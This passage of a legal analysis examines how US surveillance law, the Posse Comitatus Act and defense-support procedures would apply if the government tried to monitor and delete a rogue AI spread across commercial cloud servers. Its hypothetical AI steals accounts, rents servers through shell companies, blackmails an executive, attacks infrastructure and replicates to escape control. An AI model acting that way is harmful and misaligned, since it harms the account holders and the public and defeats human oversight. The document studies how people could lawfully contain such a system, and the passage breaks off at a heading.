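That could matter in an extreme case. An "agent of a foreign power" includes any non-US person who engages in the international proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, even if no foreign government is involved. A rogue AI that helped buyers abroad obtain a biological weapon might fit this definition. A "foreign power" also includes a group engaged in international terrorism, even one without state backing. Forty copies might arguably be such a group if their attacks endangered lives, crossed national borders and appeared intended to coerce a government. An AI that stole computing power just to keep running would not meet either definition.

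In 2004, Congress extended FISA to let the government obtain an order against a "lone wolf", a foreigner engaged in international terrorism who had no known link to any group. That provision expired in 2020. It would have been the closest match for an AI acting alone, although it applied only to a person engaged in international terrorism.

If an AI is not an entity, which is the more likely answer, the government could not obtain an order naming it as the target, but might not need an order for everything it does. A government lawyer could argue that a message from one copy of the AI to another is not "to or from a person." This argument is risky because each account is in somebody's name, and the copies presumably also send messages to people. A government operator who relied on it could be prosecuted if a judge disagreed.

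If the AI had a foreign sponsor, a judge could approve the surveillance without resolving most of these questions or deciding what an AI is. For example, if Chinese intelligence officers were running the copies, their service would be the target and the rented accounts would be the facilities it was using.

### Court orders and emergencies

To conduct electronic surveillance under Title I, the original part of FISA, the government applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears only the government's side. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the application must identify or describe the target, specify the information sought and the length of the surveillance, and propose ways to limit the collection of US persons' information. An official must also swear to the facts that justify believing that the target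 is a foreign power or its agent and that it is using the places the government wants to watch. The attorney general approves the application, and the judge must find probable cause on both points.

In the standard case, the official could not swear that a foreign power was involved. Without that involvement, the judge could not lawfully grant the application, even if it described the accounts precisely and proved that the copies were attacking the power grid.

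FISA's emergency procedure doesn't solve this problem, because it requires the same evidence about the target as an ordinary application. The attorney general can authorize surveillance before getting a court order if he or she reasonably determines that an emergency exists and that there is a factual basis for an order. The attorney general must tell a judge at the time and apply for the order within seven days.

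It could still be useful in the first hours of an incident. If the copies were taking instructions from a server that Chinese intelligence had used before, the attorney general might reasonably find probable cause and let the NSA begin surveillance. If investigators then found that the AI had broken into that server on its own, the basis for the surveillance would be gone and the NSA would have to stop.

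The president can also authorize some surveillance through the attorney general for up to a year without a court order. According to the Congressional Research Service, this authority covers communications channels that only foreign powers use and property that they openly and exclusively control. The surveillance must also have no substantial likelihood of picking up a US person's communications. A commercial cloud does not meet these conditions. A separate exception allows surveillance without a court order for fifteen days after Congress declares war.

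### Whose privacy is at stake?

No American court has recognized a right to privacy for an AI system. The legal protections belong to the people and companies connected to it, and there are usually several of them.

The developer has an interest in the model, the file of numbers that makes the AI work, which may be the company's most valuable trade secret. If the NSA copied the AI to study it, it would be copying an American company's property. The provider has an interest in its network and in whether customers trust its promises. If the AI stole a customer's account, that customer's payroll or medical records may be in the same storage. An account the AI opened through a shell company might contain nobody else's files, but the AI would still be writing to people, perhaps a contractor it had hired or an executive it was blackmailing.

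FISA defines an "aggrieved person" as the target of surveillance or anyone else whose "communications or activities were subject to electronic surveillance". A customer whose messages the NSA intercepted while monitoring the AI could qualify, even if the government had no interest in that customer.

### The *Keith* decision

If FISA does not provide for a court order to monitor a domestic AI, the president might claim the power to authorize the surveillance without one. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in 1972 in *United States v. United States District Court*, known as the *Keith* case after the trial judge, Damon Keith.

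Prosecutors had charged three people with conspiring to destroy government property and accused one of them, Lawrence Plamondon, of bombing a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Federal agents had overheard Plamondon on wiretaps that Attorney General John Mitchell had approved without a warrant. Mitchell said the taps were needed to protect the country from domestic organizations that wanted to attack and subvert the government. Judge Keith ruled them unlawful and ordered the government to disclose the recordings to Plamondon.

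No justice sided with the government. The Court held, in an opinion by Justice Lewis Powell, that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, requires the government to get a judge's approval before conducting surveillance for domestic security. The government had argued that judges could not evaluate such threats and that applying for warrants would cause leaks. Powell answered that judges regularly deal with sensitive and complicated matters. He added that if a threat was too subtle for a senior official to explain to a judge, there might not be good grounds for the surveillance.

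Powell expressly left open what the president could do about foreign powers and their agents, and Congress addressed that question in FISA six years later. He also suggested that Congress could create a more flexible warrant for domestic security cases, but it never has. A threat with no foreign connection therefore falls under ordinary criminal procedure, even if it is as serious as a foreign attack.

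*Keith* arguably should not protect a rogue AI. Powell worried that officials would use "domestic security" as an excuse to spy on political dissenters, and a rogue AI is not a dissenter. The Fourth Amendment protects "the people", so monitoring a machine that contained only the AI might not be a search of anyone. Courts also let the police act without a warrant when waiting for one would endanger lives.

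These arguments might justify a brief intrusion in an emergency, but they only weakly support a long NSA operation. The standard case involves shared servers and possibly a stolen account, so the government would be searching real people's data. Even if the constitutional argument succeeded, the NSA would still need a mission and a way to avoid FISA's criminal penalties.

### Section 702

Section 702, which let the NSA collect foreigners' communications through American providers, expired on 12 June 2026 under a sunset clause in the law that created it. The House had rejected an extension the day before, as the privacy group EPIC reported in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). According to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), one point of dispute was President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing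 official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to support an extension until Trump withdrew it.

The collection continued because the surveillance court approves the program in certifications that last up to a year, and Congress had provided that an existing certification remains valid until it expires. The court approved the current one in March 2026, though the government had not published the order by early December. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the certification's last day.

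Providers must keep cooperating until then, although some commentators have suggested that companies might refuse now that the statute has expired. The Congressional Research Service points to a 2008 case about an earlier surveillance law that had also expired. The surveillance court held that directives issued under that law remained in force and that it could still order a company to obey them.

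By early December, Congress had not decided whether to renew Section 702. In November the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the director of the CIA asked lawmakers to restore the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Supporters hoped to attach an extension to the annual defense bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Sledge reports that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, wanted to act before the new Congress arrived. Senator Ron Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms. He and other critics want the government to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications.

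Section 702 would not cover an AI system running on a US server, even with its full powers in effect. The government may use it to target only non-US persons whom it reasonably believes to be outside the United States. It had an estimated 349,823 such targets in 2025. Even if a court accepted the AI as an entity, and therefore as a kind of non-US person, the AI would still be inside the United States.

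Copies of the AI in Ireland would meet Section 702's requirement that targets be outside the United States, but the government would still have to show that software can be a "person" and that the surveillance was meant to gather foreign intelligence. Section 702 would most realistically help the NSA if the agency mistook the AI for a person abroad. Suppose the AI opened an email account as a fictitious Estonian businessman. The NSA might reasonably believe that he existed, target his address and collect some of the AI's messages from an American provider. It would have to stop once its analysts realized that he did not exist and that the sender was a program in Virginia.

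### What the server's owner can allow

A cloud provider can watch its own network without the NSA. The Wiretap Act, the main criminal law against intercepting communications, lets a provider's employees intercept traffic and disclose what they find when this is necessary to protect the company's rights or property. An AI using stolen accounts clearly threatens the provider's property, so the provider's staff could act on the NSA's advice about what to look for.

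The NSA has to be careful about how much it directs providers. Section 2.12 of Executive Order 12333 bars an agency from asking anyone else to do what the order forbids. Directing a provider also carries a constitutional risk, because courts can treat a company that searches its customers' files at the government's request as the government's agent. Telling a provider which traffic pattern to look for is fairly safe, but asking it to copy a particular customer's messages for the NSA is much riskier.

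Consent could also allow the NSA to monitor the traffic itself. FISA's definition of surveillance on a wire excludes a communication if one of the parties has consented to the interception. But the provider is usually not a party to its customers' messages. The NSA's manual similarly treats consent as permission for actions that affect the person or organization giving it. Under that definition, a provider can consent to monitoring of its own control systems, but it cannot so easily consent to monitoring of a customer's account.

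Many providers' terms of service notify customers that the provider may monitor its systems. Under the manual, adequate notice can imply consent, and the agency's lawyers decide whether a notice is adequate. A routine clause about network security probably does not give the NSA permission to read a customer's mail.

A customer whose account the AI has stolen is in a much better position to give permission, because the customer is entitled to use the account, is a victim of the intrusion and probably wants it to end. Written consent from both the customer and the provider would remove most of the privacy objections to monitoring that account. The NSA would still need a foreign intelligence purpose unless the defense secretary had assigned it another kind of mission.

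### The computer trespasser exception

In 2001 Congress added an exception to the Wiretap Act, now section 2511(2)(i) of Title 18, for hacking victims who wanted the authorities to watch the intruder. Someone acting with legal authority may intercept a "computer trespasser's" communications to, through or from a protected computer without a warrant if four conditions hold. FISA's definition of wire surveillance excludes these communications too.

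The owner or operator of the computer must authorize the interception. The provider owns the physical server and could sign an authorization within minutes. If the AI has taken over a virtual machine that a customer runs, the customer may also count as an operator, so a careful lawyer would get both signatures.

The person intercepting must be "lawfully engaged in an investigation", which is the main difficulty for the NSA. The FBI can open a criminal investigation of a computer intrusion as soon as it learns of one. The NSA has no general power to investigate crimes, and if there is no foreign connection, it probably can't lawfully open an intelligence investigation either.

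The investigator must also have reasonable grounds to believe the contents will be relevant to the investigation. Commands passing between copies of a rogue AI would easily meet this test.

The interception may acquire only communications to or from the trespasser. If the AI has an account to itself, engineers can probably isolate its traffic. If a real customer is still using the stolen account, the customer's traffic may be mixed with the AI's, and a tool that records everything would violate this condition.

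The intruder must also be a trespasser. The Wiretap Act defines a trespasser as a person who accesses a protected computer without authorization, and excludes anyone whom the owner knows to have a contract for access to it. An AI that stole a password seems to fit, but one that rented servers through a shell company may not, because the provider has a contract with that company. The provider could argue that the AI obtained the contract by fraud, or it could cancel the contract and leave the machines running so that investigators could watch. Canceling the contract is probably safer legally, but it gives the AI more time.

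The Wiretap Act's definition of "person" also causes trouble. It lists government employees and agents, individuals, partnerships, associations, joint stock companies, trusts and corporations, but unlike FISA's definition, it does not include an "entity". The act's ban on interception covers almost any electronic transfer of data, whoever or whatever sends it. On a literal reading, the ban protects messages between two copies of an AI, while the exception for trespassers does not apply because no person is trespassing. A judge might well reject that result, since Congress plainly wanted to help the owners of hacked computers. No reported decision settles the point, so an agency that wanted certainty would ask for a warrant.

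### Emergency disclosure

In an emergency, a provider can also hand over information it already has. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers to give customers' messages and records to the government voluntarily, but it makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency "involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. The provider can then turn over the contents of communications and account records relating to the emergency without a court order.

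The exception would cover an AI that was interfering with ambulances or a water treatment plant, but not one that was only stealing money or computing time, however much it stole. In a case of theft, the provider could still disclose what was necessary to protect its own property. The government can ask for disclosure under this exception, but the provider decides whether to agree, and the exception does not allow the government to access the machine itself.

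The act allows disclosure to any federal agency, so a provider could lawfully send the files to the NSA. The NSA's manual treats volunteered information as collected. The NSA may keep material about a US person for up to five years while it evaluates whether the material can be kept permanently. If a company repeatedly volunteers information about US persons that is irrelevant to the NSA's mission, the NSA has to address the problem. A provider with forty copies of a rogue AI on its servers would do better to call the FBI, which can investigate the intrusion and ask the NSA for technical help.

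## Does the ban on military law enforcement cover shutting down software?

The Posse Comitatus Act would probably bar Cyber Command from deleting a rogue AI from a US server if the aim were to help the FBI stop a crime, but probably not if the main aim were military, such as protecting the Pentagon's own networks. No court is known to have decided whether disabling a program counts as law enforcement. The closest known case involves a Navy investigator who searched civilians' computers for evidence but did not damage them.

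### The Act and its origin

Under the Posse Comitatus Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Use of Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, and Space Force* (2021), anyone who willfully uses any part of those five services "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws" can go to prison for up to two years. A posse comitatus is the group of residents whom a sheriff could summon to help keep the peace. The Act exempts only uses that the Constitution or Congress has "expressly authorized".

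Judge Breyer (2025), in *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief*, traces the Act to the end of Reconstruction. After the Civil War, federal troops stayed in the South and enforced federal law. During the 1876 presidential election, they stood near polling places in Florida, South Carolina and Louisiana so that former slaves could vote. Rutherford Hayes won narrowly after disputes in those three states, and Southern Democrats wanted the troops gone. Representative William Kimmel, who introduced the bill in 1878, warned that a president could use the army to "substitute his will for law". Breyer acknowledges that many of the bill's supporters cared more about keeping Black Southerners from voting.

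The word "expressly" was a compromise between the House bill, which had no exception for powers found in the Constitution, and the Senate bill, which had one without that word. The exceptions in federal statutes are mostly narrow, such as those that let military officers help enforce quarantines and let troops remove trespassers from national parks. The Insurrection Act is the broad exception, but none of these statutes mentions computers. Section 394 of Title 10 is a poor candidate for a new exception because it says it does not authorize any specific operation.

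### Who has to obey it

A second statute applies when the military helps the police. Section 275 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Restriction on direct participation by military personnel*, requires the defense secretary to issue regulations that keep service members from directly participating in "a search, seizure, arrest, or other similar activity" unless other law authorizes it. Congress passed the section in 1981. Its wording fits a computer operation better than the Posse Comitatus Act's does, because an operator who enters an account and deletes files may well be searching and seizing.

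The regulations are in Department of Defense Instruction 3025.21 (*DoDI 3025.21*, 2013). It covers all military support of civilian law enforcement, including planning, and applies to the department's civilian employees as well as its troops.

All three sets of rules bind a uniformed operator at Cyber Command. The command draws its people from the armed services, so a sergeant at Fort Meade is still "part of the Army" while working for a joint headquarters. The rules apply even if the sergeant never leaves Maryland. The Act punishes whoever "uses" the troops, so a civilian official who gave the order could be guilty too.

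The law is less clear for NSA civilians. The NSA is not part of any of the five services that the Act names, and section 275 applies only to a "member" of a service, which a civilian analyst is not. Read literally, neither statute covers an NSA civilian who deletes a program. The Pentagon instruction does, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, but violating it is not in itself a crime, and the department can amend it. Using NSA civilians to avoid the Act would also be legally doubtful if a general planned the operation and service members helped carry it out.

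### The tests from Wounded Knee

The courts developed their main tests after the 1973 siege of Wounded Knee, South Dakota. Armed supporters of the American Indian Movement occupied the village for about ten weeks while FBI agents and federal marshals surrounded it. The armed forces lent vehicles and equipment, flew reconnaissance and gave advice. Prosecutors later charged several people with obstructing officers who were lawfully doing their duty. The defendants argued that the officers had not been acting lawfully because the military's help violated the Posse Comitatus Act.

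Trial judges who heard much the same facts applied different tests and reached different results. One asked whether civilian officers had made "direct active use" of soldiers to execute the law. Under that test, the military could lend the FBI a truck but could not send a soldier to make an arrest. Another asked whether military involvement had pervaded the officers' activities, which could happen even if no soldier touched a suspect. A third asked whether the military had subjected citizens to power that was "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory", meaning it had told people what they must or must not do.

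Breyer treats these as versions of a single question: whether the military executed the law or actively helped to execute it. Courts have allowed a fair amount of indirect help. The Navy did not violate the Act by housing and transporting a prisoner for the FBI, and the Air Force did not violate it by telling civilian authorities about an unidentified plane. An NSA analyst who tells the FBI which servers a rogue AI is using is doing something very similar.

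The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* states more generally that the armed forces execute the law when they perform a task assigned to a civilian part of the government or one that serves solely civilian purposes. On this account, whether they are executing the law depends less on what a soldier does than on whose job it is.

Instruction 3025.21 permits actions whose primary purpose is to further a military or foreign affairs function, even if the police also benefit, as long as that purpose is not a pretext. Military police can therefore detain a civilian who breaks into a base.

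The executive branch has recently read this exception broadly. In August 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that soldiers may arrest trespassers "just outside" the national defense areas that the administration has created along the Mexican border. The office reasoned that detaining anyone whose presence is unauthorized serves a military purpose, because soldiers cannot know in advance who is a spy. Cushing and Masnick quote the opinion at length and ridicule it in *posse comitatus*, their collected posts on the subject, but they concede that no precedent contradicts it. A government lawyer could adapt the argument to a commercial cloud that holds Pentagon data, by claiming that an intruder in a neighboring account might be about to attack that data and that nobody could tell until it was too late. The Office of Legal Counsel might accept this argument even if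 a court did not.

### A Navy investigator and every computer in Washington State

*United States v. Dreyer* is the decision closest to a military operation on American computers. In 2010 Steve Logan, an agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS), began looking for people sharing child pornography online. Logan was a civilian employee based in Brunswick, Georgia, according to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Michael Dreyer*. He used a program called RoundUp to find computers sharing known illegal files. The program could not single out members of the military, as Courthouse News Service's *Search Mistake Won't Affect Kiddie Porn Proof* reported, so Logan's search covered all of Washington State.

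RoundUp found a computer that was sharing such files. Logan used an administrative subpoena to learn that the internet connection belonged to Michael Dreyer, a civilian. NCIS gave the information to the local police, and Dreyer eventually received an 18-year sentence.

Dreyer argued that prosecutors should not have been allowed to use the evidence. In 2014 a three-judge appeals panel agreed. Berzon (2014) wrote for the majority in *USA v. Michael Dreyer* that the Navy should not have been investigating "anyone in the state of Washington", whether or not they had a connection to the military. Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain also found a violation but would have allowed the evidence.

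A larger group of Ninth Circuit judges reheard the case in 2015 and again found a violation. They reaffirmed *United States v. Chon*, which held that the limits apply to NCIS and its civilian agents, according to Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Dreyer* (2015). Breyer later described the ruling as an application of the "pervading" test, since Logan's work was the basis for the police search warrant.

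But the judges let prosecutors keep the evidence. They blamed the violation on the Navy's "poor understanding" of the rules and said the government should get a chance to "self-correct" first, according to the ABA Journal's *9th Circuit*. They left open the possibility of suppressing evidence if the violations continued. Owens (2015), in *United States v. Michael Dreyer*, joined by two colleagues, agreed with the result but objected to that warning.

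After *Dreyer*, Cyber Command can't escape the limits on military law enforcement just by arguing that its staff work remotely, use only software and arrest nobody. All of that was true of Logan, the NCIS agent, who was thousands of miles away and still broke the rules. The Posse Comitatus Act did not name the Navy at the time. The limits on NCIS came from the statute now numbered 275 and its regulations, so those rules can matter in court even where the Act itself doesn't apply.

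The decision also has limits as a precedent. Logan was gathering evidence for a prosecution, which is law enforcement by any definition, and NCIS, unlike the NSA, is part of the Navy. The Ninth Circuit covers the western states, so its ruling would bind a federal trial judge in Oregon but not one in Virginia, who could still find it persuasive.

### Is deleting a program law enforcement?

The ban on military law enforcement arguably does not cover shutting down software, because there is no suspect. Police work means finding people who have broken the law and holding them accountable. A rogue AI cannot stand trial, and probably cannot commit a crime, because criminal statutes apply to persons. A soldier who deletes it does not give orders to any citizen or gather evidence. Deleting it looks more like disarming a bomb or shooting down a stray drone than making an arrest.

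Some official opinion supports distinguishing protection from law enforcement. In 1971 William Rehnquist, then head of the Office of Legal Counsel, advised that troops could stop protesters from blocking federal employees from getting to work, because this was not law enforcement. Breyer agrees with that conclusion. Soldiers who stop an AI from attacking the Pentagon's servers are likewise protecting the government's ability to function.

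The opposing argument is that the Act prohibits using the military to "execute the laws", not just to arrest people. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids breaking into accounts, so stopping a program that does this is one way to enforce that statute. Civilian agencies are already responsible for this work, and the White House's August 2026 program against foreign cybercriminals treats such work as law enforcement. If the Congressional Research Service is right that it matters whose task the military is performing, a Cyber Command team that deletes an AI for the FBI is executing the law.

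The deletion may also be a seizure, which section 275 explicitly mentions. The Supreme Court treats a meaningful interference with someone's possession of property as a seizure, even if the owner is not a suspect. Shutting down a virtual machine that belongs to a real customer would normally qualify, and so might deleting the only copy of something the developer owned. The argument is weaker if the AI rented the account through a shell company and the developer still has the original model, because it is then hard to identify anyone who lost something they had a right to keep.

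The bomb comparison helps the military less than it first appears to. The Department of Defense lists separate enclosures in Instruction 3025.21 for bomb disposal in support of civilian police and for domestic terrorism. It evidently treats both as forms of support to law enforcement that need their own rules. It does not assume that a task falls outside law enforcement support because a soldier handles an object instead of a person, or that a serious enough crime becomes a military matter.

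A cloud provider that invites Cyber Command in is not being compelled, and it would have little reason to complain that soldiers seized its server. But looking through the server is still a search even with the provider's consent, and a soldier who does a search that the FBI would otherwise do to solve a crime is still taking part directly in law enforcement.

The argument that the Act applies is stronger in the standard case, where there is no evidence of a foreign sponsor and the victims are private companies. An operator who enters the accounts, finds the forty copies and deletes them has done the central part of the job, even if an FBI agent is present. That looks like "direct active use", and it may pervade the FBI's operation as well. The answer changes if the copies are attacking military networks or a foreign government is running them, because the primary purpose is then plausibly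 military. The hardest case would be an AI without a sponsor that was shutting down power stations across several states. Stopping it could be described as defending the country, which is a military purpose, or as keeping criminals out of power stations, which is ordinarily a civilian one. The cases provide no way to choose between those descriptions.

### The Los Angeles deployment

In June 2025, after protests against immigration arrests in Los Angeles, President Trump put 4,000 members of the California National Guard under federal command, and about 700 Marines joined them. California sued in *Newsom v. Trump*. After a three-day trial, U.S. District Judge Charles Breyer ruled on September 2, 2025 that the administration had violated the Posse Comitatus Act.

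Troops had blocked roads, formed perimeters and controlled crowds during raids by civilian agents. At one drug operation in Mecca, more than a hundred miles from Los Angeles, they outnumbered the agents they were supposed to protect. Breyer found that the troops' actions exercised compulsory power over the public and pervaded the agents' work, and he emphasized that the violations were systematic. Marines had also briefly detained a veteran outside a federal building and handed him to the police as soon as they could, but Breyer thought that incident was too isolated to count as a violation.

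Breyer's ruling on exceptions bears most directly on a rogue AI. The government claimed that the president has an inherent constitutional power to use troops to protect federal property, personnel and functions, whatever the Act says. He answered that the Act recognizes only express exceptions, not implied ones. He relied on the Supreme Court's 1952 decision that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep up production during the Korean War. He also thought the claimed power would have no limit, because it would let soldiers accompany any federal employee whose job involved some risk. A president who ordered Cyber Command to protect "critical functions" from an AI, without citing a statute, would make a similar claim.

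Careful wording would not have made the operation legal either. An Army representative had emailed federal agencies telling them to request troops for "protection" instead of "security" and to write "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance". Breyer took the email as evidence that officials knew they were evading the Act, and added that it did not matter whether they believed an exception applied. By the same reasoning, calling a law enforcement job "cyber defense" may not exempt it from the Act.

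The decision has had little practical effect so far. Breyer's injunction covered only troops deployed in California, and the Ninth Circuit suspended it after two days. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Newsom v. Trump*, the appeals court put the case on hold in January 2026 pending its decisions in related appeals. A July summary described the litigation as still under way, and there appears to be no later ruling on the Posse Comitatus question.

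On October 23, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel held in a related appeal that Trump had probably acted illegally in taking control of the Guard at all. That ruling concerns a different statute. It matters here mainly because the judges gave the president only limited deference, as Somin (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*. Courts in the western United States may now be less willing to accept a president's word that an emergency requires troops.

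### Who could sue over a secret operation?

Very few people could enforce the Posse Comitatus Act. It gives victims of a violation no right to damages, which neither side disputed in *Newsom*. The Justice Department could prosecute, but the defendants would be officials of its own branch of government, quite possibly ones who had followed the department's legal advice.

A state has a better chance of being allowed to sue. Breyer allowed California to sue because policing is traditionally a state's responsibility and federal troops had intruded on it. He rejected the state's other grounds, lost money and public fear. Virginia could make the same argument if Cyber Command regularly hunted criminals on servers there. But an injunction only prevents future violations. A single operation that deleted forty copies in ten minutes would be over before anyone could file a complaint, and a judge might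 consider it too isolated to justify an injunction.

A company or customer whose files disappeared could show a real injury, which many people who sue over secret programs cannot. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the Army's surveillance of civilians because the plaintiffs complained only that the surveillance discouraged them from speaking freely. The Court added that judges could hear claims of actual injury from "military intrusion into the civilian sector". Residents of Wounded Knee later persuaded an appeals court that a military cordon around their village could be an unreasonable seizure under the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court has since made it much harder to win damages from federal officials for violating the Constitution.

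The owner of the files would also have to find out that the government was responsible. A business whose server crashed during a rogue AI incident would naturally blame the AI. If it suspected the NSA or Cyber Command and sued, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security and sometimes ends the case.

Someone on trial for releasing the AI could invoke the Act, as Dreyer did, to ask the court to suppress evidence that Cyber Command had found. Under *Dreyer*, the request would probably fail unless the military had kept breaking the rules after courts had clarified them.

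In practice, the armed forces mostly enforce the ban themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2018) attributes the Act's greatest effect to the military's habit of compliance. That habit depends on the legal advice troops receive. In Los Angeles, every soldier and Marine had training on the Act, with slides listing twelve things they must not do. An instruction then came "all the way from the top" of the Pentagon that four of the twelve, including crowd control, were allowed.

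## How can a civilian agency or a company ask for military help?

A civilian agency can ask the Defense Department for help against a rogue AI by sending a written request for assistance. A private company usually can't send one, so a cloud provider would have to persuade the FBI or CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, to ask on its behalf. If the Pentagon agrees, the agency gets skilled people and their tools, but nobody gains a new power to search or disable a computer. The main steps are established policy. Applying them to AI requires a little inference, because the rules depend on how much harm an incident does, not on who or what caused it.

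### Who leads the response

The White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), better known as Presidential Policy Directive 41, divides incident response among civilian agencies. The FBI leads the "threat response", which means investigating the attack, identifying who is responsible and looking for ways to disrupt them. The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads the "asset response", which means helping victims protect and repair their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence support.

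The Pentagon leads the response to a cyber incident only on its own networks. Under the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the defense secretary manages the response when an incident affects the Defense Department's information network. On a commercial cloud, the military has a supporting role.

A rogue AI's activity would fit the directive's definition of a cyber incident, which covers any event on a computer network that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the security of computers or the information on them, regardless of who the attacker is. But the directive assigns lead agencies only for "significant" incidents, meaning those likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health or certain other national interests. An attack on hospitals by forty copies would qualify, but if the copies were quietly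 using stolen computing time, the incident might not, at least until officials learned what they were.

In a significant incident, the agencies work through a temporary Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which can include the affected company. The Pentagon and the NSA also sit on the White House committee that coordinates policy during such incidents, so General Rudd's staff would probably hear about a rogue AI early. Under the directive, taking part doesn't change any agency's legal powers, and each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless the agencies' heads agree otherwise.

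### Which versions are in force?

Directive 41 still appears to be in force. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), a list of current policies compiled by the Pentagon's cybersecurity office, listed it in November 2025. The chart isn't conclusive, because it also listed a 2013 directive on critical infrastructure that President Biden had replaced in 2024. But no replacement for Directive 41 seems to have been published.

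The directive also ordered a National Cyber Incident Response Plan, completed in 2016, which explains how agencies, states and companies should work together. According to CISA's *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023), an update was due by the end of 2024. CISA published the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) that December, but marked it as a draft and not the government's final position. CISA can revise only the plan, not Directive 41 itself, although Bracken (2024), in *CISA pitches updated cyber incident response plan as an ‘agile, actionable’ framework*, called the draft an update to the directive. CISA has since closed the draft to public comment, and no final version seems to have followed, so the 2016 plan is probably still current.

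The Pentagon's main rule for answering requests is Department of Defense Directive 3025.18, *Defense Support of Civil Authorities (DSCA)* (2010). The Pentagon last amended it in March 2018, and that version was still on its website in March 2026.

A 2017 memorandum, numbered 17-007, added special rules for cyber incidents, but it is much less clear whether those rules still apply. Davis and Biller wrote that the memorandum was due to expire in June 2021 and that the Pentagon was turning it into a permanent policy. CSIAC's *DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2024) still listed it in March 2024, but the November 2025 edition did not. The Pentagon may have replaced it, canceled it or let it lapse. Its rules are still the best public guide to how the military would handle a cyber request.

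### Sending the request

Suppose the provider's engineers are closing the AI's accounts in Virginia but can't keep up with the new copies. They call CISA, which sends its own specialists but soon has none left to send. CISA decides it needs a team from Cyber Command.

The provider could not have asked the Pentagon for help directly. Directive 3025.18 allows requests from government bodies, but private organizations can ask only for help with special events such as international sports competitions. The Congressional Research Service notes that state governments should ask for federal help only when their own resources are overwhelmed. The lead federal agency then makes the request to the Pentagon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020), and in some cases a military liaison called a Defense Coordinating Officer validates it.

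CISA has to make its request in writing and promise to reimburse the Defense Department's costs. Under memorandum 17-007, as Davis and Biller describe it, a cyber request must also state that the recipient understands some of the help may come from the military, through the lead agency. The request must also include written permission for the department to access the relevant systems and information.

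The written permission could raise the same problem as consent to monitoring, because the provider can sign for its own systems more easily than for a customer's account.

### How the Pentagon judges it

The request goes to the office of the Defense Department's executive secretary, and officials evaluate it for legality, lethality, risk, cost, appropriateness and readiness. The Pentagon designed these criteria mostly for responding to hurricanes and riots, and some of them matter little for cyber work.

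Lethality is the potential for deadly force by or against the troops, and risk concerns their safety. Neither should be a problem for a team working from Maryland. The cost would probably be small compared with that of a major flood. Appropriateness is whether helping serves the Defense Department's interest, which is easier to show if the provider also hosts military data.

Readiness would probably cause more argument, because it concerns the effect on the military's other missions. Cyber Command has a limited number of teams, and an AI attacking American companies may also be attacking the Pentagon. Memorandum 17-007 particularly emphasized how a request would affect the military's own networks and capabilities. Commanders might also be reluctant to use a secret tool on a machine where the AI could record it and learn how it works.

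Legality is the most important criterion when a request involves a rogue AI. The Federation of American Scientists, summarizing a Pentagon manual on civil support, reports that requests normally go through an initial legal review and that a key factor is "identifying the authority that directs or allows" the support. The lawyers therefore need a legal basis for what the team would do, and CISA's need for help is not one.

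### Who approves, commands and pays

Who approves a request depends partly on what the civilian agency wants. The defense secretary has delegated the power to approve many requests to the assistant secretary responsible for homeland defense, who must tell the secretary immediately after using it. The secretary personally approves most help to law enforcement. The assistant secretary can approve nonlethal help to a law enforcement agency only if it is unrelated to functions such as arrest, search and seizure.

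If CISA asked for engineers to help the provider secure its control systems, the assistant secretary could probably approve the request. If the FBI asked for a team to enter the AI's accounts and collect evidence, the request would probably have to go to the secretary, and the limits on military law enforcement would be a serious obstacle. Directive 3025.18 sets no deadline for answering an ordinary request, so either answer could take much longer than the minutes an AI might need to copy itself.

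Once an official approves the request, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff releases the orders. The troops stay under military command throughout. An FBI agent can tell a Cyber Command team what the bureau needs, but cannot give the team orders. This protects the chain of command, but it also means two organizations must agree on each important step while copies of the AI keep moving.

An agency that asks for military help normally pays for it, usually under the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency buy goods or services from another. The buyer must decide that the order is in the government's interest and that a private firm could not do the work as conveniently or cheaply. CISA could plausibly make that case for work that requires Cyber Command's experience with hostile software, but less easily for routine work that security firms sell. Only federal agencies can place these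 orders, so a cloud provider can't use the Act to hire Cyber Command.

The assistant secretary can waive up to $500,000 in costs for support to law enforcement if the work is part of normal training or operations, or if the military benefits about as much as it would from training. Pursuing a rogue AI would be unusually good training, so the Pentagon might well waive the costs.

### The 2018 election request

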